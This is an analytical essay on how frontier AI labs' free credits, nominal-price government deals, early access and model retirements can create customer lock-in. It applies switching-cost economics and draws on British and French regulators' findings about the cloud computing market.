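# Lock-in from frontier AI labs' credits, access deals and early access programs

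## What labs offer and what lock-in means

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models, but they also offer startups free usage, give governments and universities access at a nominal price, and let chosen partners use unreleased models. The recipients, who also include researchers and evaluators, get a strong tool cheaply or early. They may also end up with work that runs well on one lab's model and badly on any other, which makes leaving that lab expensive. Economists call this lock-in.

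### How customers reach a frontier model

Most people use frontier models through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Software developers mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send text to a model and receive its answer. Labs charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per token. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and $20 per million tokens of output (what the model writes). At those rates, a 150-word summary of a 1,500-word memo costs a little over one cent. The total can be higher with models that reason in tokens the customer never sees, which OpenAI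 bills as output.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, so a company that already rents computing from one of them can add the model to the same bill. Aggregators offer hundreds of models from competing developers through a single account and API. The leading aggregator, OpenRouter, publishes usage figures and is the source of much of the public evidence on how customers choose between models.

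In all of these cases the customer rents access to the model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, and a lab that keeps the weights private can set the price, refuse a customer or switch the model off. Buying through a reseller changes little. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a closed model hardly varies between sellers, which they attribute to contracts requiring uniform pricing. An agency that buys Claude from Amazon still depends on Anthropic. Control of the deployment can also matter more than the wording of a contract. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) makes this point about a US government contract with OpenAI. The contract's wording permits broad use, but OpenAI offers the model only in the cloud and keeps control of the deployment and its safety systems, which may restrict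 the government in practice.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models, and competing companies host the same model for a fee. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 hosts for some of these models, and prices about 90 percent below those of closed models with the same benchmark scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models more easily and that nobody can recall such a model after release. The impossibility of recall gives some protection to customers worried about dependence, because no developer can retire a copy they already hold.

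### Credits, promotional deals, early access and retirement

Credits are free usage that a lab or cloud company gives away, usually with an expiry date. Anthropic gives every new API user a small amount for testing, and startup programs offer larger amounts. A lab's credits pay for that lab's models, while a cloud company's credits tie the recipient to that cloud but may let it choose among the models sold there.

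A promotional access deal gives a whole institution access at a nominal price for a fixed period. The largest American example is OneGov, run by the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies. OneGov offered agencies ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for a dollar or less per agency, under deals ending September 30, 2026, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

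Early access is the use of a model before its general release, or without one. Some of it is sold at listed prices. According to *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price page for its model marketplace, Claude Mythos 5 requires approval, which customers must request from their Anthropic account team. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers for approved security defenders, under the name Daybreak. Recipients gain access to something their competitors may be unable to buy at any price. Independent evaluators, which test labs' models and report on them, also depend on early access when they test a model before its release.

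Model retirement is the date after which a lab no longer serves a model, and the notice period is the time between the announcement and that date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11, including the August 2025 snapshot (a dated, fixed version of the model). Customers who built on that snapshot had about 16 months before they had to move to another model. OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT and the API on separate schedules. GPT-5.1, for example, left ChatGPT in March 2026 but stayed available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Retirement also affects customers who pay full price, but it belongs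 beside the other three arrangements because it limits how long anything a recipient builds will keep working.

### Switching costs and lock-in

A switching cost is anything a customer must spend or lose to change suppliers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces these costs to investments that a buyer makes in one seller and would have to make again with the next. Closing a bank account and opening another takes time, and a new software package has to be learned. A frequent-flyer program creates a switching cost through pricing alone, since a traveler who changes airlines forfeits the free trip.

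AI customers face all three kinds. A company that changes labs has to rewrite its prompts and test the results again. Its staff have to learn how the new model behaves, and the company loses any volume discount it negotiated. For chat users, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points to the accumulated conversation history and the personalization based on it, which do not easily move between providers.

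Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Suppose a firm pays a lab $100,000 a year, a rival would do the same work for $60,000, and the firm plans two years ahead. Moving would save it $80,000 before switching costs. The firm would move if switching cost $30,000, but at $150,000 it would stay and be locked in. A customer with high switching costs is not locked in if no rival offers anything better. It has lost nothing so far by staying, but it is exposed if a better rival comes along or its supplier raises the price. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, write that lock-in hinders customers from changing suppliers when efficiency changes and gives the vendor market power over them.

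A large enough saving can outweigh switching costs. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the much cheaper models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* also gives this example.

Behavioral lock-in occurs when habits, training and workflows keep people from switching, even though no technical or contractual barrier stops them. Tillipman thinks the OneGov deals produce this kind of lock-in. "Most people just stay with whatever it is," Tillipman said at a webinar in August 2026, according to FedScoop, adding that having to destroy a Claude account full of projects would bring on tears. An agency's staff may not want to switch even when a second chatbot is available the same day.

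Multihoming means using two or more competing suppliers at once. It should weaken lock-in, because a customer with a working second supplier has already done some of the work of switching. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found multihoming in all four of the popular OpenRouter apps he examined. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code sent most of their work to Claude Sonnet 3.7, but a good share to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and some to DeepSeek. There is less sign of multihoming in data from Microsoft's cloud. More than half of the firms there used only one model in a given month, and most of the others still put over 90 percent of their usage on a single model, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Those firms were choosing almost entirely among OpenAI's models, so even the ones that used several may have had only one supplier. The figures are therefore weak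 evidence of how many customers could leave a lab.

### What lock-in is not

Customers can stay loyal to a model without being locked in. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude also scored lower on a public coding test, 60.4 percent against 72.9 percent. Yet it kept the larger share of use on OpenRouter, where customers can easily change models. Fradkin leaves open whether users stayed because Claude was better in ways the test missed, or because of its branding or tighter integration with coding tools.

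I'd call the same caution for a claim in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, 

which treats the hold of closed models on OpenRouter as a sign of switching costs, only fair. Between May and September 2025, by its figures, closed models processed roughly 80 percent of the tokens there at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90 percent of the performance. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so technical switching costs are an unlikely explanation for what happens on it. Demirer and colleagues suggest two others: capability tests may miss real differences between models, or buyers may mark open models down for weaker reputation, privacy worries or thinner customer support. OpenRouter is also a poor guide to large institutions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes its customers as the buyers who can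 leave, and expects enterprises with validated integrations (connections to their own systems that they have already tested and approved) to migrate more slowly.

A firm can depend on a technology without depending on one supplier. A hospital cannot do without electricity, but it may have a choice of power companies. Similarly, a firm that runs its customer service on an open-weight model can take the same model to another host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that hosts of one model differ in speed, reliability, price and the length of text they accept, so the firm would have to test again. Still, its switching cost is far below that of a firm whose product relies on the quirks of one closed model.

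Finally, lock-in differs from a contractual obligation, which lasts for a stated term. Lock-in has no end date and often becomes apparent only when the contract expires. OpenAI's OneGov subscriptions do not renew automatically, FedScoop reported, so from October 2026 no agency had to keep ChatGPT under that deal. Agencies may still not have felt free to drop it. Contracts can also contribute to lock-in, for example when a customer would lose a negotiated discount by leaving.

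### Two agencies that renew

A customer is locked in to a lab when it would switch to a rival if moving took no time, work or money. For example, two government agencies might both renew at full price when their promotional access deals with the same lab end. One compared three labs' models on its own work and found this lab's the best. The other would prefer a rival, but stays because moving would take a year of rewriting, security review and retraining. Only the second is locked in, though the two agencies' purchasing records would look identical.

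In practice, renewing on merit is harder to distinguish from lock-in. The first agency may face the same year of work if it ever wants to leave, and the best model seldom stays the best for long. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter in 2025 typically kept its place for only a few months. An agency that renews on merit one year can therefore be locked in the next without having changed anything. The second agency also risks finding that the rival it prefers has fallen behind by the time it completes the year-long move.

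Habit also distorts the comparison. Staff who spent the promotional year with one chatbot may sincerely rate it best because it is the only one they know well. Some of that preference reflects real value, since people get better at using a familiar tool, and a sensible agency would count it. But staff would have become just as familiar with a rival's chatbot if the rival had made the cheap offer. A fair test would need staff with equal practice on both products, and an agency that took only one lab's offer has no such staff.

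Labs' giveaways raise the questions of whether subsidized access creates lock-in and whether lock-in makes recipients less willing to criticize the lab, audit it or publish what they find. A recipient's dependence does not show that the subsidy caused it, because the recipient might have bought the same product at full price and become just as dependent. Testing for an effect requires comparing recipients with similar organizations that got no subsidy, or observing what recipients do when the subsidy ends. Lock-in could discourage criticism because a startup that cannot leave its supplier has a reason not to annoy it, and an evaluator that loses access can no longer study the lab's models. But recipients may also stay silent because they are grateful, their contracts forbid publication, or they have no complaint. Some customers who cannot leave complain more loudly, since they have no other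 way to put pressure on the supplier.

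## How a discount can lead to lock-in

A supplier can gain from selling below cost if its customers will find it expensive to leave later. Economists have modeled this pattern since the 1980s, with banks, airlines and phone companies in mind, and US procurement rules call it "buying-in". The models let us estimate how much a lab could recover from a customer it won with a subsidy, and they show why the customer may lose nothing by accepting the subsidy.

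### The discount and the later markup

Farrell and Klemperer's core model has two periods and two identical suppliers. Each supplier wants to sell one customer one unit per period, and neither can commit to future prices. Once the customer has bought from one supplier, switching to the other costs the customer s. In the second period, the rival won't price below its own cost, c₂, so the first supplier can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer. Because both suppliers know this in advance, they bid against each other for the first sale until its price falls to c₁ − s, where c₁ is the first-period cost.

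Suppose the service costs either supplier $100 per period and switching costs the customer $30. The customer pays $70 in the first period and $130 in the second, for a total of $200. It would have paid the same total if switching were free, so the discount works like a loan that the customer repays through the markup.

This result requires suppliers to pass their whole future gain on to the customer as a discount, and Farrell and Klemperer list several reasons why they may not. A very low price attracts people who take the bargain and never buy again. Suppliers may also spend the money on marketing instead of price cuts. And when customers can choose how much to buy, they buy too much in the cheap period and too little in the expensive one. For example, a startup with free usage may design its product around long prompts and dozens of model calls that it would not have paid for.

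Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, work out the same trade for a service with a monthly bill, using internet providers as the example. If many providers compete, a new customer's discount equals the switching cost s, and the regular monthly price exceeds the provider's cost by s × r/(1 + r), where r is the monthly interest rate. Together, these markups are worth s today. With a switching cost of $240,000 and interest of 1 percent a month, the markup is about $2,400 a month for as long as the customer stays.

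A supplier with more freedom over its prices can collect faster, but the customer's switching cost still limits the total. Teaching notes from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business describe a phone customer for whom changing carriers costs $100. The carrier can raise that customer's price until all the future extra charges are worth $99 today. If they are worth more than $100, the customer leaves.

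### The largest premium a customer will bear

The same reasoning gives a rule for an AI customer. Let S be its switching cost, q the monthly cost of having a rival do the same work, and T the number of months it expects to need that work. If its present lab charges a premium m over the rival's price, staying costs (1 + m)qT and leaving costs qT + S. The customer stays as long as

m < S / (qT)

The premiums over the whole period add up to mqT, so the lab can never collect more than S.

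Token prices alone are a poor guide to q. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 at token prices 70 percent below those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But running one standard set of benchmarks cost only 57 percent less on K3, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, because K3 used more tokens.

A startup with S = $240,000, q = $100,000 and T = 24 has a premium ceiling of 240,000 / 2,400,000, or 10 percent. The lab could charge it $110,000 a month and collect $240,000 in premiums over two years. If the lab had won the startup with $500,000 in credits, the premiums would not cover the credits.

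A large company with S = $3 million, q = $1 million and the same two years has a ceiling of 12.5 percent, close to the startup's. But the lab can collect $3 million from it, six times the value of the same credit. The amount a lab can recover depends on S in dollars, and the percentage is a poor guide to it.

Discounting future payments changes these figures only slightly. At 1 percent a month, the startup's ceiling rises to about 11.3 percent, since it would pay S at once and the premiums later. The cost of the credit matters more. Giving away $500,000 of usage costs a lab whatever it spends on serving the tokens, plus any sales it would have made anyway. If serving costs 40 percent of the list price, the lab spends $200,000 on serving the credit, which the startup's $240,000 in premiums would cover. At the same ratio, the lab earns a margin of $1.44 million on the startup's $2.4 million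 of usage without charging any premium. A generous credit can therefore be a sound investment even if the lab never charges a premium, so its size is not evidence of a plan to raise prices later.

A customer can lose money by choosing too short a T. A startup that expects to rebuild its product in two years is right to count 24 months. But if a startup keeps its product for longer and only ever looks two years ahead, it will conclude each time that staying is cheaper. After five years at the ceiling, it will have paid $600,000 to avoid a $240,000 cost.

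### What the switching cost consists of

Besides new prompts, tests and staff training, S for an AI product can include retraining a customized model, reconnecting software tools and getting new security approvals.

The search company Tursio had to redo its prompts and tests to upgrade from one OpenAI model to another. Its product turns plain questions into database queries, and its engineers had tuned their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98 percent of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3 percent. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and did not fill in what users left unsaid, such as sorting by date when someone asked about a trend "over time". Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100 percent. Even a 2-point drop matters because each customer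 question triggers 33 model calls on average, and a business will not keep a database tool that makes errors it cannot predict. Moving to a different lab's model is unlikely to take less work.

The customer must do much of this work before it knows whether the move is worthwhile. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, explains that prompt and model are coupled, so a rival's model tested with prompts written for the old one will look worse than it is. A fair comparison requires rewriting the prompts first, and a customer that skips this step will tend to conclude that its current lab is best.

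S varies widely with how an application uses the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports the median amount of code that open-source projects on GitHub changed when they replaced a retired model.

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents that use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from a document store | 307 | 7 | 155 |
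| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning, which means training a lab's model further on the customer's own data, is the hardest case to switch from because the tuning does not carry over to a different base model. The sample of fine-tuned projects is small, though, and in the subset of migrations that Kim's team checked by hand, the three heavier types were closer together, at 224 to 411 lines of code. Lines of code also leave out much of the work, such as security reviews and staff training. Only about one project in ten added any test or evaluation code when it changed models, and projects that skip testing keep their switching costs low by accepting the risk instead.

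Agent tools are the source of lock-in most likely to grow. An agent is a model that takes actions through other software, so it needs credentials, permissions and integration with the customer's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools, makes some of this portable. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applications built on MCP still handle login and model selection in partly provider-specific ways. Stored memory and document indexes on a provider's servers are also hard to export. The survey concludes that switching providers can become harder even while token prices fall.

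Routing software, which lets an application send the same request to any of several labs, can reduce lock-in. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that it will lower switching costs over time, and that lock-in will be strongest where a product relies on one model's particular features or tuning. Kim found routing software in only about 3 percent of migrations, and those still needed a median of 20 added lines. Even with a router, someone has to check whether old prompts work on the new model.

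Losing a caching discount is a trivial switching cost. Providers charge less for rereading text they have recently stored, or cached, and a customer who moves a long conversation to another provider loses that discount. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a small open model on a laptop graphics card, processing a 65,536-token history afresh cost 237 times as much as reading it from the cache. But the customer pays for the fresh reading only once per conversation, which comes to 26 cents for a history of that length at Claude Opus 5.5's input price.

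Money does little to speed up security approvals. Banks, hospitals and public agencies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and they must review each new lab. A customer that buys models through a cloud company it has already approved may avoid part of that review. Staff habits are harder to value in money. Farrell and Klemperer cite psychological research in which people came to prefer products they had previously chosen or been given, which suggests that free products can also build loyalty.

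These switching costs do not always count in full. Suppose $100,000 of the startup's $240,000 is for prompts and tests. When its lab retires the model, the startup has to do that work even to move to the lab's own successor. Going to a rival then costs only $140,000 more, and the ceiling drops from 10 percent to 5.8 percent. Retirement is therefore the cheapest time to leave, but only 8 percent of the migrations with a named destination in Kim's sample went to another provider.

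### Premises and objections

The worry about labs' giveaways combines several claims:

- The discount wins a customer that would otherwise have chosen differently.
- Using the product builds up a switching cost.
- When the discount ends, that cost exceeds what the customer would gain by moving.
- The lab can then charge the customer more, or serve it worse, than a rival would.
- What the customer received at the start does not make up for this.

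The discount has caused lock-in if the first three claims are true, but the customer has lost money only if the last two are true as well. The evidence from Tursio and GitHub concerns the buildup of switching costs, which is the best supported of the five claims. There is also older evidence that incumbents keep customers. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of the 1970s that found, even after controlling for other reasons to prefer the existing vendor, that federal agencies tended to buy mainframe computers from it.

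A buyer who foresees the markup can demand compensation in advance. The startup has already received $500,000 of usage. If it would otherwise have paid for that usage, it comes out at least $260,000 ahead despite being locked in, because the premiums total at most $240,000. Compensation in advance protects buyers less when one person takes the discount and another pays the markup. An official may accept a promotional access deal and leave the renewal to a successor's budget, and a student may learn on a free tool that a future employer has to buy. Farrell and Klemperer raise the same concern about buyers who were not party to the original bargain.

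Economists also disagree about whether switching costs raise prices across a whole market. Suppliers want to charge existing customers more, but they also compete harder for new ones. Farrell and Klemperer think higher prices are more likely. Dube, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, found that prices can fall instead, and *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* concludes that switching costs are a concern only in concentrated markets. By that test, AI is becoming less of a concern. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the usual index of concentration, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The market still has few sellers, since 2,086 is roughly the level that five equal firms would produce.

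Labs publish price lists, and a lab that raised its list price to exploit old customers would drive away new ones. This protects startups better than large companies, which probably negotiate private discounts that the lab can shrink at renewal. A large company could insist on a fixed renewal price, but Farrell and Klemperer point out that suppliers can also exploit locked-in customers through low quality, and quality is hard to write into a contract. An AI customer would need terms on speed, usage limits and how long the lab will keep serving the model. Even with a fixed price per token, the customer's bill could rise, because a successor model may use more tokens for the same task.

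**Falling token prices.** Du finds that token prices have dropped about 600-fold since 2020, with the price of economy models halving every 1.1 years and of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. Flagship models show no clear downward trend, so falling prices give less protection to customers who need the best model. Even where prices are falling, the premium should be measured against a rival's current price, not last year's bill. Suppose the market price of the startup's usage halves to $50,000 a month, but its lab cuts its price only to $60,000. The startup may be pleased that its bill has fallen by 40 percent, but it is paying a premium of 20 percent. That is exactly its new ceiling, since S has stayed the same while q has halved.

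Part of a price gap may also be payment for quality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found many users willing to pay extra for quality. To find the premium due to lock-in, a customer has to compare its lab's price with that of a rival that does the work equally well.

A rival lab can use credits to pay customers to switch, as phone companies and credit card issuers do with cash and discounts. If the rival covers an amount R of the switching cost, the ceiling falls to (S − R)/(qT). An offer of $150,000 would cut the startup's ceiling from 10 percent to 3.75 percent. Such offers may be the best protection customers have, but they protect some customers more than others. In a model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, where suppliers can offer newcomers a lower price, customers with low switching costs take the offer while those with high ones stay and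 pay more. A rival can easily win a customer whose product consists only of prompts. A customer that needs a year-long security review is harder to win, because credits pay for tokens and cannot shorten the review.

**Credits let startups compare models cheaply.** *Lock 'em Up!* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) describes a cycle in which customers choose a brand, sample it, become entrenched as they get used to it and invest in it, and end up locked in. Sampling barely limits the customer's freedom. A startup with small credits from several labs can find out which model suits its product before it commits, whereas without credits it might have picked the best-known name. The risk at this stage falls on the supplier. Shapiro and Varian mention book clubs that sell eight books for a dollar and may never see the customer again. If one startup in four goes on to pay, and each credit costs the lab $200,000,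 the lab must earn back $800,000 from every one that stays. That is far more than the $240,000 it could collect in premiums, so it depends on ordinary margins and has reason to keep the product good.

A few hundred dollars of credit pays for a trial, while enough to run a live product for a year also lets the product become dependent on the provider. The larger credit therefore gives the recipient both a bigger benefit and a higher switching cost.

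### Capital subsidies and business customers

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft on the website of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, extends the argument from single customers to the whole industry. It estimates that AI chips last one to three years before they fail or become outdated, while companies spread their cost over five or six years in their accounts. If a company invests $100 billion a year, half of it in computing hardware, that hardware costs $16.7 billion a year when spread over three years but $8.3 billion when spread over six. The draft calls the difference, also $8.3 billion, a capital subsidy, because it makes the company look more profitable than it is and attracts cheaper capital. It estimates the subsidy for the whole industry at $25 billion a year.

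Cloud companies then rent computing cheaply to their partner labs, the labs set low prices for businesses, and the businesses build those labs' models into their operations. This takes about three years. The true costs become clear in the fourth and fifth years, but by then switching means months of engineering, new compliance certifications and penalties for ending multi-year contracts. The draft compares this with Google, which stayed dominant in search even though users could leave with one click.

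The accounting step is the weakest. A depreciation schedule changes reported profits but not the cash cost of the chips, so the subsidy depends on investors taking those profits at face value. The draft mentions that Barclays analysts had cut their earnings forecasts by up to 10 percent to correct for this. It also lists Google as writing off computers over four years, which would halve the $8.3 billion gap to about $4.2 billion. The claim about lock-in does not depend on this step, however, because any cheap capital, including money from investors who knowingly fund losses, could pay for the same low prices.

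The draft also predicts that model capabilities will level off and that integration will then determine who wins. Capabilities have kept rising since it appeared. If a customer's lab falls behind, the growing gap in quality acts like a price premium and pushes the customer closer to its ceiling. If the lab keeps up, the customer gets the improvement without switching. The draft argues similarly about falling costs. Better chips help every supplier, and incumbents pass the gains to their existing customers, while a newcomer must still persuade each customer to pay S. By the bound, the newcomer has to undercut the incumbent by more than 10 percent to win the startup and more than 12.5 percent to win the large company. Discounts of that size are possible in this market.

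Finally, the draft asserts that switching costs are high without measuring them. Its optimistic scenario mentions that routing software exists and that many providers already support OpenAI's API format, which makes code portable. The draft considers this scenario less likely than durable lock-in and treats the two as alternative futures for one market, but both can be true at once for different customers. Switching was easy for the GitHub projects that changed six lines, while durable lock-in fits a bank with certified systems, a multi-year contract and hundreds of trained staff.

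## What cloud computing showed

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage, gave startups free credits and large customers volume discounts about a decade before the AI labs did. Regulators in Britain, France and the European Union have since studied what happened to those customers. Regulators can demand contracts and accounts that outside researchers never see, so they have the best available evidence on whether such offers lead to lock-in.

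### How the clouds won and kept customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened in 2006, Microsoft's Azure in 2010 and Google's cloud in 2011, according to the *Cloud services market study* (2023) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. AWS introduced its startup credit program, Activate, in 2013, and Microsoft and Google run similar programs. The credits cover a startup's early bills, which are small, while its engineers make the design choices that will be hardest to undo. Ofcom called the first choice of provider a critical moment, because customers tend to increase their usage with that provider afterwards. It found that the big providers compete mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time. Farrell and Klemperer's model predicts this when leaving is expensive.

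Larger customers negotiate committed-spend discounts, in which they promise to spend a set amount with one provider and get a percentage off that rises with the amount. Suppose a firm uses £10 million of computing a year at list prices. If it commits to all of it, it gets 10 percent off and pays £9 million. If it moves £3 million of that work to a rival and commits to only £7 million, its discount falls to 5 percent and it pays the first provider £6.65 million, which is only £2.35 million less. The rival therefore has to offer almost 22 percent off to match a provider that gives 10 percent. Ofcom worried that these discounts keep customers from trying a second cloud for part of their work.

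Cloud services also vary widely in how easily customers can move them to another provider. Rented servers and storage, which regulators call infrastructure as a service (IaaS), work much the same on every cloud. Platform as a service (PaaS) includes databases, analytics and tools for running applications, and each cloud designs these its own way. An application written for DynamoDB, a database that only AWS offers, needs rewriting before it can run on Azure, while one that uses an open-source database can usually move with modest changes. Many customers prefer the proprietary version because it saves them work. Ofcom accepted that some of these differences come from innovation, but it also saw AWS and Microsoft make functions available to competing services late, or not at all.

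Finally, customers pay egress fees to move data out of a cloud, while moving data in is free. AWS's list prices in 2025 ran from 9 cents a gigabyte down to 5 cents for large volumes, so moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out in one month cost about $54,000. Ofcom found that the three big clouds charged 5 to 10 times as much as some smaller rivals, such as OVHcloud and Oracle, and that the fees probably exceeded the extra cost of providing the service. The fees weigh more heavily on multihoming than on switching, because a customer leaving for good pays once, while one that stores its data in one cloud and analyzes it in another pays every time the data moves.

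### What the British regulators found

Ofcom estimated that AWS and Microsoft together had 70 to 80 percent of the UK market in 2022. It suspected that egress fees, technical barriers and the structure of committed-spend discounts were keeping customers from switching, and it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator. After an independent inquiry group had spent almost two years on the case, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well.

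By then the market was worth £10.5 billion a year and had been growing by nearly 30 percent annually. Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40 percent of infrastructure services, and Google had 5 to 10 percent. The platform layer was less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20 to 30 percent and AWS at 10 to 20 percent. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider in a year. Using several providers was more common, but even large customers that did so kept most of their spending with one.

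The CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year. The 5 percent is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. Under the bound on premiums in the previous section, a customer that looks three years ahead will accept a 5 percent premium if switching would cost it more than about two months' bills.

The inquiry group criticized some of the cloud providers' practices and cleared others. It found that technical differences and egress fees lock customers into their first choice of provider. It also found that Microsoft harmed competition by charging AWS and Google more to license some of its software, such as Windows Server, than it charged customers who ran the same software on Azure.

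The CMA found that committed-spend discounts, which had worried Ofcom, did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could match them and still make a profit. It also found that credits were not currently harming competition, though it acknowledged that smaller cloud providers might be unable to match the big three's credits and that harm could follow if credits grew or covered more. This is the most direct official finding on the cloud equivalent of the labs' credits, and it favors the suppliers.

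### What customers said about egress fees

Ofcom's customer research found that 78 percent of respondents wanted egress fees cut or abolished. That is weak evidence of lock-in, since most people want lower fees. More usefully, the CMA wrote to large UK customers of five providers to ask whether they had switched or considered switching, and what had made it hard. Customers who had never considered switching had to explain why. The research firm Jigsaw also interviewed customers for the inquiry.

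According to the CMA's *Appendix O*, only a few of the customers that had switched or considered it brought up egress fees unprompted. One said the fees would not make its top five considerations and might not make its top ten. Another had never paid more than 0.5 percent of its monthly bill in egress fees and said the main cost of switching was time and effort. Jigsaw's interviewees also cited technical problems more often than egress fees.

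But the fees mattered a great deal to some customers. One expected to have to move petabytes of data. Another, which was leaving Google for AWS, considered the fees when choosing which data to take. A research institution routinely moved large datasets between clouds and found this slow and expensive. One customer estimated that the ongoing egress cost of using two clouds was ten times the one-off cost of leaving. Another felt it had to buy its backup service from AWS, although the service lacked features it wanted, because sending the data to an outside backup company would cost too much.

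The CMA also noted that such answers may understate the importance of the fees. A firm that gives up on switching because of the engineering work never prices the data transfer. Firms may also have designed their systems around the fees years earlier. One customer had kept related projects with a single provider to avoid them, so its egress bill would have looked small even though the fees had influenced what it bought.

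Google, AWS and Microsoft all dropped egress fees for departing customers in early 2024, after the CMA collected this evidence. AWS said at the time that over 90 percent of its customers already paid nothing to move data out, because the first 100 gigabytes a month were free. But the largest users, who make up a small share of customers, account for a large share of revenue.

### Does low switching prove lock-in?

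A switching rate below 1 percent does not show whether customers are trapped or happy, and neither do the identical purchasing records of the two agencies that renewed. Some of the CMA's respondents were plainly happy, including one that said its provider had continued to meet and exceed its needs. Others had moved to the cloud too recently to think about moving again. Customers generally told the CMA that the big clouds offered quality and innovation, and prices had risen for some services and fallen for others.

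The rate also doesn't count a firm as switching if it leaves its old applications where they are and builds its next one on another cloud, which is the easiest way to change suppliers. In a market growing by 30 percent a year, almost a quarter of each year's spending is new. Microsoft has gained share in infrastructure since 2020 while AWS has lost it, and with so little switching, most of that shift probably came from new work. Because the rate is calculated per customer, it gives a two-person startup the same weight as a bank.

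I think the case for lock-in rests on other evidence: the technical barriers, the long run of high profits, and the weaker competition for existing customers than for new ones. High profits are ambiguous too, since large clouds have lower average costs than small ones and would earn more at the same prices. But if satisfied customers could easily leave, providers would have to keep their terms good, and not every provider seems to have felt that pressure. A customer can be satisfied and not realize how exposed it is until its terms change. One customer first told the CMA that it was broadly satisfied, but later reported that its provider had hardened its stance, gave less recognition to its existing business, and pushed deals that increased lock-in.

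The British evidence indicates that some customers are locked in, particularly those with a lot of data or systems closely tied to one cloud's proprietary services. Ofcom expected others, such as those using only basic infrastructure, to be able to switch fairly easily. Nobody has measured how many customers fall into each group.

Amazon and Microsoft rejected the July 2025 decision. Amazon complained that the inquiry ignored clear evidence of strong competition. Microsoft called the market more dynamic than ever and objected that the proposed measures left out Google, which was growing quickly. Both arguments have some force against the finding on concentration, but they don't explain why customers need so much engineering work to leave.

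### Limits on credits and exit fees

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, was more worried about credits than the CMA was. In a June 2023 opinion on the cloud sector, it distinguished ordinary free trials from the larger credits that the big cloud providers give selected startups. It feared that these larger credits would draw young companies into one provider's system and that smaller providers could not match them. Such opinions analyze a market and do not find any company at fault.

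Parliament responded in May 2024 with a law that limits how long cloud providers can give credits and forbids them to demand exclusivity in return. A government decree must define the types of credit and set maximum durations of no more than a year, including renewals. The government planned to issue the decree in November 2024, but in spring 2025 the tracker kept by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, still listed it as pending. Another decree under the same law appeared on May 30, 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2025-484 on implementing Article 29 of Law No. 2024-449* shows that it concerns interoperability, meaning how well different clouds' services work together. No credits decree appears to have been issued since.

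Even with a decree, a one-year limit would be an odd tool, because it restricts how long a startup can use a credit but not how much the credit is worth. A cloud provider could offer the same €100,000 to be spent within twelve months, which would give the startup a reason to build faster and use more of the provider's services before the credit expired. The ban on exclusivity seems more useful, because it lets a startup hold credits from two providers and compare them on live work.

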